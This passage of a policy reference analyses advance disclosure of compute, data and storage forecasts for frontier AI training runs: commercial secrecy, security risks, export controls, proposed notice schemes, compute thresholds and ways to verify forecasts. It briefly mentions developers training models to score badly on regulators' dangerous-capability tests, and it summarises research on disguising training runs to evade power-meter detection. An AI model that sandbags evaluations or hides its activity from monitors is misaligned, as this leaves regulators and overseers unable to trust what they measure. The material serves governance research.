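A report to a government avoids this problem because officials do not sell competing models. If they keep the report confidential, each company still has to set its schedule and prices without knowing its rivals' plans.

Belfield argues that publication should not raise competition concerns either, since customers and new companies get the information too. That is probably true in most cases, but public announcements can help rivals coordinate. In 2016, container shipping lines agreed to change how they announced price rises after the European Commission objected to the effect on competition. A company that published a forecast because the law required it would probably face less legal risk than one that published voluntarily.

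When developers need to learn from each other, for example about protecting their systems, Belfield suggests they share only what is necessary or go through a third party or a government. An intermediary could collect every company's forecast and give back only the industry total. If there were very few companies, though, each could subtract its own figure from the total and get a fair idea of the others'.

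## What security risks would advance disclosure create?

A forecast of a training programme's compute, data and storage needs could help someone steal or sabotage a model, or show a rival state how fast a country's developers are moving. Reporting forecasts confidentially to a government would address most of the commercial objections to disclosure, but it would help less with security because foreign intelligence services could try to steal them from the office that collects them. The seriousness of each risk depends on how much a forecast adds to what adversaries know, and they already know a lot about the largest data centres.

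### What anyone can already see

Epoch AI finds large data centres through news reports, company statements and commercial satellite images. According to its *Methodology*, they can be told apart from warehouses and factories by their combination of cooling units outside the buildings or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Local permits add details. Diesel generators pollute the air, so the owner normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application may give the number of generators, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

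The cooling equipment also reveals roughly how much power a site's computers can use, because that electricity ends up as heat. Researchers count the units and fans, estimate how much heat each unit can remove, and adjust for heat from other equipment. At a Google site in Omaha, they estimated that seven cooling towers provided 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit. About 80 per cent of Epoch AI's power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Errors can be larger, as at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where the researchers first mistook the type of cooling and got 1.5 gigawatts, unrealistic for a building of that size.

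By November 2026, the Amazon campus that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken Colossus 2 as the largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), at about 1,037 megawatts to Colossus 2's 946. The ranking puts OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 megawatts. It also includes projections, such as 2,263 megawatts for the Microsoft site in Wisconsin in 2028. The sources Epoch AI (2026) lists for Colossus 2 include the local utility's update on power requests, SpaceX's prospectus and a chip count that Musk announced.

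Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 per cent of the world's working AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. A year earlier, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, it put its coverage at about 15 per cent of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered. The totals differ slightly, but coverage has clearly grown. The intelligence service of a large state, with its own satellites and more staff, presumably sees more.

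Americans can study Chinese sites in the same way. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power for its computers and computing power equal to about 81,000 H100 chips.

Satellite images cannot show who is using a site or for what. Epoch AI notes that even a perfect analysis of a building can fail to reveal this, because rental arrangements are often secret. An adversary can usually find the largest sites and estimate their size, but may therefore not know which one will train a particular model, or when.

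### Theft and sabotage

Some details of a training run would help an attacker much more than others.

| Disclosed before the run | What outsiders can already find out | What it adds for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute in FLOP | A wide range, from capacity and earlier models | Very little, since it gives no place or time |
| Memory and storage | Total memory, if they know the chips | Very little |
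| Site | Location and size of most of the largest sites, but often not their use | Which site to concentrate on |
| Start and end dates | Guesses from past releases | When the run will be under way |
| Protective measures | Almost nothing | Where the defences may be weak |

Someone who knew only a training run's total compute could not tell which site the developer would use, because a smaller cluster can do the same work over a longer period. An extremely large total would narrow the possibilities, because very few sites could complete such a run in a few months.

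How much an attacker gains from the other details also depends on how well the developer protects itself. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, provides the usual scale for rating this protection. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry for the report. The scale has five levels, each defined by the attackers that a system could probably stop.

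| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

A developer at RAND's security level 2 is exposed to a serious criminal group whether or not it publishes its dates. At level 4, RAND expects a developer to treat details of its protection as sensitive, so publishing them would undermine the level it claimed. RAND considered level 5 out of reach in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to define what level 5 would require.

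RAND's security levels cover the theft of weights but not sabotage. Knowing a training run's dates would probably help a saboteur more than a thief, because someone who wants to delay the model has to act before or during the run, while the weights of a closed model remain worth stealing long after training ends. Developers already plan for interruptions, which limits the damage from a single stoppage, but quietly corrupting a run could do far more.

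Belfield considers the objection that naming the cluster for a run would invite cyberattacks. He replies that the locations of large runs will become increasingly obvious, because a gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for training and is too big for serving users. This argument is weaker now that sites such as Colossus 2 train several models at once and also serve other companies. Naming the site would therefore give an attacker more information than Belfield expected.

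Belfield's fallback proposal is more convincing. If publishing full details would increase the risk, companies would give them only to trusted bodies such as their home governments. A company would say publicly whether its security was good enough to meet its commitments, and the government would also learn its RAND security level and what measures it had taken.

### What a rival state would learn

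A rival government can already track a country's computing capacity through satellite images, company announcements and investor filings. A compute forecast would also show how much of that capacity a developer planned to use for one model. That could influence how quickly the rival funded its own projects, though it would probably learn more from several years of forecasts than from one.

A forecast that included the model's expected ability would be more sensitive, because it would show how efficient the developer's methods were. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold gain each year. If a developer expected to match a rival's model with a third of the compute, the rival could conclude that its own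 methods were about a year behind, though it would not know what the developer's methods were.

States act on what they learn about each other's training arrangements. The clearest recent example is the American decision to restrict Chinese developers' use of chips in other countries.

### Why Chinese developers have reason to hide their chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Many Chinese laboratories got around this by using NVIDIA chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that chips used remotely in this way could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

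The legal status of remote access to advanced AI chips was unclear. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security had previously advised that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power.

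That limit equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 35 per cent of peak speed, 750 H100s would need about 15 months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so almost any large run on rented foreign chips would exceed the limit. The rule also covers chips already in place if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (2026).

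A Chinese developer that fully described its hardware could therefore reveal which foreign data centre supplied it, and put that supply at risk. If the United States bars the export of those chips to China, the developer would also have to explain how it got them. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had used such chips for their latest models.

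What is publicly known about hardware at DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, fits this motive.

| Model or company | Public information about hardware | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800 chips | DeepSeek's report |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 512 H800 chips | DeepSeek's *Nature* paper |
| DeepSeek-V4 | No total GPU-hours | DeepSeek's report |
| DeepSeek-V5, in training | Huawei chips | Unnamed people |
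| Moonshot | Rented chips, mostly overseas | Unnamed people |

NVIDIA designed the H800 for the Chinese market to comply with the first American controls, so naming it in 2025 did DeepSeek little harm. The V4 report in 2026 left out the chip time. If DeepSeek had been worried only about revealing the size of its runs, it would probably have withheld the numbers of parameters and tokens too, but it published both. However, the change came before the November rule, and DeepSeek may just have followed its competitors in publishing less.

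The evidence on Moonshot is second-hand. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a person with knowledge of the company's operations, who said that Moonshot rents the computing power for training and prefers overseas providers. The same person estimated that the new rule could delay its next flagship model until around the middle of 2027. Moonshot did not respond to the report.

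Companies that use Chinese chips have less reason to be discreet. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, by Tech Buzz China, discusses a claim by the Chinese technology company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If DeepSeek completes V5 on Huawei hardware, it may also want to publicise that.

Withholding information also protects Chinese developers less than it did, because the new rule makes other companies collect it. Suppliers have to ask whether a foreign data centre has Chinese customers, and should treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Governments can learn about training capacity this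 way without asking the developer, but not the size or dates of a training run.

Export controls cannot explain why American companies, which can buy these chips legally, publish even less about their hardware than DeepSeek has.

### An office that holds every forecast

A government office that collected forecasts from all developers would hold information that no single company has. A spy who stole its files could rank the country's developers and see when each expected to finish its next model, whereas one company's file would reveal only that company's plans.

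In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports on planned training runs. It called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on how to collect and store it (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would have sent their first notices by email, but their answers to the department's later questions about security would have been far more useful to an attacker.

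The department had already collected some of this information through a compulsory survey, which it sent in January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop the most powerful models. US law generally requires officials to keep such answers confidential, but someone could still steal them. RAND points out that several American intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches, and a civilian office would probably be easier to break into.

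The European notice would be less dangerous if leaked because it need not include the site, the dates or the security measures. The lack of detail also makes it less useful to people preparing for a model. Fuller documentation that the AI Office requests later would need more protection.

A forecast is also harder to guard than a model. Weights fill terabytes, and RAND expects their size to make theft easier to notice, but a forecast fits in a short email. Like the technical know-how that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied, it can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The researchers mainly recommend limiting how many people have the complete picture. A reporting office could do this by keeping each company's plans separate from its security details, though staff would then find it harder to compare the two.

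AI companies' plans already leak without a central office collecting them. Journalists obtained an OpenAI memo on its capacity and spending documents it prepared for investors. Tech Buzz China describes a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed the company's computing infrastructure and Huawei's systems in detail. These cases show that outsiders want internal plans and sometimes get them, though none shows that a foreign state wanted a forecast for a particular training run.

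### Notice as protection

Advance notice can also make a run safer. Belfield argues that it would help national cyber agencies deter or prevent espionage and sabotage against the training data and the cluster. An agency that knew where and when a run would take place could warn the company about current threats and watch more closely during the run. Companies may need this help, because RAND thinks reaching its highest security level will probably require support from national security agencies.

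In 2024 the Commerce Department gave a related reason for asking about security. It warned that hostile actors might disable or manipulate a model, and said the government could not easily rely on a model without knowing it was robust against such attacks. The department mainly wanted to know which models were secure enough for products used in national defence, and it did not promise to protect training runs.

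Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that the strongest protections, such as isolated buildings and thorough staff vetting, could take years to prepare. Neither the European two-week deadline nor the American six-month horizon would leave enough time. Agencies would have to start preparing when a company planned the site, which they can often learn about from permits. A forecast for a single training run would then help mostly with short-term work, such as warnings and monitoring.

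The site and dates of a training run are among the most useful details for both defenders and attackers, which is a good reason to tell a few officials but not the public. Total compute is of little use to an attacker and, on its own, of little use to a cyber agency. Security is therefore a weak reason to keep total compute from the public, although a government may still not want a rival state to know it.

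The case for telling officials more also depends on developers being able to trust their own government. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of domestic operations. A detailed notice to officials there could help those services gain access to the weights.

Public evidence cannot show how often advance notice would prevent an attack, or how often a leaked forecast would help an attacker. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public.

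## What kinds of advance disclosure have been proposed, and what would each achieve?

Most proposals for advance disclosure would tell officials more than the public. The most complete is in a January 2025 paper by Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, which builds on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that sixteen companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. In the first commitment, the companies agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models throughout development, including "as appropriate, before and during training". They also agreed, in the seventh, to be open about how they assess these risks, with the exceptions for risk and commercial secrets described earlier.

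Belfield combines the two. A company that assesses a model before training it already has information it could share then. The commitments do not list that information, so he proposes a list of eight items.

| What the company would share before the run | Belfield's view on publishing it |
|---|---|
| Expected start and end dates | Weigh the public benefit against the commercial harm |
| Expected compute in FLOP | The same |
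| A description of the pre-training data | The same |
| Expected abilities, and whether they approach a risk threshold | The same |
| How the company will monitor abilities and risks during the run | Publish, without exposing security weaknesses |
| Site, owner, energy source and computing power of the cluster | Weigh as above, but give full details only to governments if publishing them would increase risk |
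| Security measures | Publish only whether they are good enough, and give governments the details |
| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | Publish, since companies usually do so after training anyway |

His division between the public and governments is clear only for the last few items. For dates, compute, data and expected abilities, he describes what the public would gain and what the company might lose, but does not say which matters more. So a company could accept his argument and still publish no compute figure. He also does not say how long before the run a company should report.

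None of the eight items covers memory or storage. Under the data item, a company would describe its dataset, for example how much biological sequence data it contains and how the company guards against tampering. Belfield seems to assume that officials would also know the dataset's size, because he wants them to compare it with the compute and the length of the run. The omission of memory and storage fits his purpose of helping governments prepare for what a model can do, since the number of disks reveals almost nothing about that.

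The comparison he suggests can be tried on the invented run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP from the section on commercial secrecy. At 20 tokens per parameter, the usual formula gives about 26 trillion tokens. If the company reported only 5 trillion, the formula would imply 6.7 trillion active parameters and less than one token per parameter. Officials would have good reason to ask for an explanation, but the mismatch would not prove that the report was false, because developers sometimes depart from the usual ratio on purpose, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-8B.

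### A shorter notice that officials could check

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed a narrower notice to the European Commission. They recommend that developers send it once they have decided how much compute to allocate, typically three to four weeks before pre-training. Developers would send more detail after training and again when the model is final.

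The first notice would include the length of the run, the number and type of chips, the share of the chips' peak speed the developer expects to reach, and basic facts about the model's design. Officials could use these to recalculate the compute. They could also work out the cluster's total memory from the chips and, if the notice gave the number of parameters, estimate roughly how much of it the model needs. This is the closest any of the proposals comes to a memory forecast, but it would give no information about storage.

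Erben and colleagues estimate that training runs typically last two to six months, so testers would have about three to seven months' notice before pre-training finished, rather than only three or four weeks. They base this timing partly on informal conversations with employees of AI companies and warn that practice varies. Under the Commission's guidelines, a standard notice contains only the compute figure and the method used to calculate it.

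### Compute as the trigger

Most proposals use a compute threshold to decide which training runs developers must report. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk, but argue that better measures come too late. Officials can test a model's abilities only once it exists, and count its users only once it is on sale, whereas a developer can estimate compute from its plans. Heim and Koessler would use the threshold as a first filter, and use later tests to decide which safety measures a model needs.

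Pistillo and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, reach a similar conclusion. They add that thresholds mostly spare universities and small companies, because large runs are expensive. Developers also cannot easily stay under a threshold without making a weaker model, but they could train a model to score badly on regulators' tests for dangerous abilities.

Abilities can also appear unexpectedly. GPT-3 models could hardly do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when scores jumped. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If the jumps are real, a notice based on size is useful even when the developer expects nothing unusual.

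Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argues against compute thresholds because better data, better model designs and post-training can all improve a model without much more compute. Cohere develops language models, so it has an interest in the outcome. One of the paper's examples is Aya 23, which has 8 billion parameters and outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. But BLOOM dates from 2022 and Aya 23 from 2024, so the comparison mainly shows that a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Compute could still separate stronger from weaker models of the same year.

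Cohere also argues that risk depends on how people use a model. A model that searches a historical archive can do less harm than a similar one that summarises hospital notes. Cohere compares compute thresholds to judging the danger of electricity by wattage alone, regardless of whether it powers a refrigerator or runs through a loose live wire. Developers might also keep their training compute just under the threshold and improve the model in other ways.

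These are good reasons not to judge a model's danger by its compute. They matter less for a rule about resource forecasts, because compute is what the developer has to report. Cohere suggests a threshold based on the top scores in regularly updated tests. That threshold could trigger a notice before training only if developers had to predict their models' scores, which Meta did for Llama 3.

### How many runs a threshold would cover

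A fixed threshold covers more models every year, and Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many more in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They assumed that the compute used for AI would grow about fourfold a year, that 30 to 40 per cent of it would go to training released models, and that this share would be divided among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. The table shows their middle estimates, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

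| Rule | 2025 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, total by the end of the year | 45 (32–64) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, total by the end of the year | 7 (3–11) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, new models that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and the observed counts fell within its ranges. This is a weak test because they built the method with data from the same years. Their database also leaves out less notable models, so the real counts are probably higher. Erben and colleagues separately forecast counts for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, with ranges running from 25 to 2,007 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The forecasts agree on the direction of change but are too uncertain for an office to use in planning its staffing.

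Tying the threshold to the largest run would keep the workload steady. However, companies would not know in advance whether a planned model was covered, and leading companies could time their disclosures to move the threshold. The size of the largest run would also be hard to keep confidential, because if a regulator announced a threshold of one-tenth of that run, anyone could multiply by ten. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, which would reduce the number of notices for a time, and reviewing it twice a year.

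### Ability gained after the main run

Recent work has mainly added to the case against compute thresholds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of a measure that can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and the compute a model uses while answering have become more important. It proposes defining advanced AI by performance instead, as any system no more than a year behind the best. CERRE (2025), a European policy research centre, warns that FLOP thresholds may quickly become a poor guide to risk and tie the law to one technical approach.

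Counting reinforcement learning in the total, as the European rules do, deals with part of the problem. The compute a model uses while answering is harder to include. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no current regime attaches duties to it. In the paper's hypothetical example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might reach an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training, by reasoning for longer or making many attempts. Developers also cannot reliably forecast this compute before training, because it depends on how customers use the finished model.

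*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that thresholds work only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous. More efficient methods weaken the second condition every year, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also argues. The first condition could fail if developers learned to train one large model across many small clusters. One possible response is to limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, because large models need a lot of it.

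None of this work offers a better measure that is available before training. The case for using a compute threshold to trigger a notice has therefore held up better than the case for using one to judge danger.

### Would forecasts fail in the way data rules do?

Shen and colleagues argue that rules requiring companies to describe their training data often fail in three ways. Their evidence comes mainly from legal analysis and other industries, so it shows how such rules can fail but not how often. Each problem could also affect compute and storage forecasts.

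A disclosure rule may require information that does not serve its purpose. An author who wants to know whether a model was trained on her book needs to search the dataset, which a general summary does not allow. Officials can use a compute forecast in FLOP to see whether a model will cross a threshold, but testers and electricity planners need dates and sites, which a total does not include. The purpose of a storage forecast is even harder to identify because, as with Llama 3, the text for one run may fill only a tiny part of a company's disks.

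The disclosed information may go unchecked. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples of food products and found that 48 per cent misstated their vitamin A and C content, but officials later gave up such testing. Officials could check compute more easily than data, as an earlier section explained, and storage falls somewhere between them. A cloud provider knows how much disk space it rented out, but a developer that owns its disks can delete old checkpoints and leave little evidence.

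People may also be unable to act on what they learn. If every good model trains on much the same web pages, customers who dislike this have no alternative. A forecast sent to a safety institute avoids this problem because the institute can change its plans in response. A published FLOP figure would mean little to most people unless journalists or researchers explained it.

A disclosure rule can distort what companies report even when they comply. After the United States made sesame labelling compulsory, more foods listed sesame as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalised for reporting too much than too little. AI developers might likewise forecast too high if only low forecasts led to fines, and testers would then prepare for larger models than they received.

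### Checking a forecast

**Cloud provider records** are probably the most practical check on developers that rent their chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate each customer's compute with the chip-based formula described earlier. They would report the totals twice a year to the US export control bureau or to approved auditors. A provider that did not know what share of peak speed the chips reached would use a standard assumption.

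Each cloud provider sees only its own part of the work, so officials would have to combine reports for a company like Anthropic, which uses several providers. A company that owns its chips has no outside provider to report on it. Erben and colleagues also point out that the European Commission may lack the legal power to demand these records, and that cloud companies may resist because of their duties to clients.

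Erben and colleagues propose another check, in which developers estimate a run's compute both from the chips and from the model and its data. The two estimates usually agree within a factor of two, so only larger gaps would be suspicious. Some differences have innocent causes. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a developer declares 10²⁵ FLOP while its chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵, because they repeat calculations to save memory. Officials could also investigate models that score unusually well for their reported compute, though some of those would simply be well designed.

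Power use could show when a training run starts and ends. In each training step, which lasts about a second, the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter outside the developer's control could detect this pattern. In simulations, their method recognised at least 96 per cent of training runs when the operator was not hiding them, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

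The researchers then tried eight ways of hiding a run. Only one defeated the method, and it worked by making the amount of work vary enormously from step to step. The strongest form of this tactic hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small-scale tests, training this way took 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same loss.

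Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms. Their simulated site also used nine-tenths of its AI power for one main job, whereas Musk described seven models training at once at Colossus 2. Even a perfect meter of this kind would confirm a forecast's dates but not its FLOP.

**Hardware receipts** could eventually count the FLOP directly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a secure processor to AI chips to record how much computation went into each intermediate result. The processors would pass these records along and add them up to a total for the finished model. They could also count the training data, which bills and power meters cannot do. This would require new hardware in very large numbers of chips, so it cannot help with forecasts made now.

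**The final figure** is the simplest check on a forecast's accuracy. BLOOM, for example, used about 7 per cent less chip time than its developers had budgeted. One much larger gap might reflect a change of plan or a failed run, but it would be harder to excuse a developer whose runs always turned out far larger than forecast. The comparison works only if the developer reports the final figure on the same basis as the forecast, including the same stages of training.

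### Four designs compared

The proposals suggest four basic ways to organise disclosure. The comparison in the table below is this reference's own.

How useful a public range is depends on its width. Under the assumptions of the earlier cost example, a range from 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would imply a chip bill of $160 million to $480 million. Readers could not work out the exact cost, but they could still tell the run from one ten times larger.

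A confidential report could be made public a year after the run, which was the minimum delay for project reports under EuroHPC's 2024 rules. Training compute is growing about fivefold a year, so by then the report would describe a run about a fifth the size of the newest ones. Rivals could do little with it, but researchers could compare the forecast with the result.

Reporting by providers would count as advance disclosure only if it covered reservations as well as past use. A 66-day run could start and finish between two half-yearly reports of past use. A reservation shows the chips and dates but not what the customer will do with them.

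Any of the first three designs could also cover memory and storage if the developer disclosed the model's parameter count and how many checkpoints it plans to keep. However, an exact parameter count would help rivals, as explained earlier.

| Design | What it tells its audience | What it costs the developer | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact public figure** | Everyone learns the size and approximate cost of the run | Rivals learn them too, and investors notice a missed target | Officials can use provider records; outsiders can estimate after release, but poorly for closed models |
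| **Public range** | Everyone learns the rough scale of the run | Little, unless the range is narrow | Outside estimates after release, except near the edges of the range |
| **Confidential report, published after a delay** | Officials can learn the dates, site, chips and compute in time to prepare; the public gets an exact but old record | Some paperwork, the risk of a leak, and eventual disclosure of past costs | Provider records and power use during the run, then the final figure |
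| **Reporting by the compute provider** | Officials learn how many chips each customer uses and for how long, but not the size of the model or its data | Little work, but less control over what officials learn | Bills and power use; it misses developers that own their chips |
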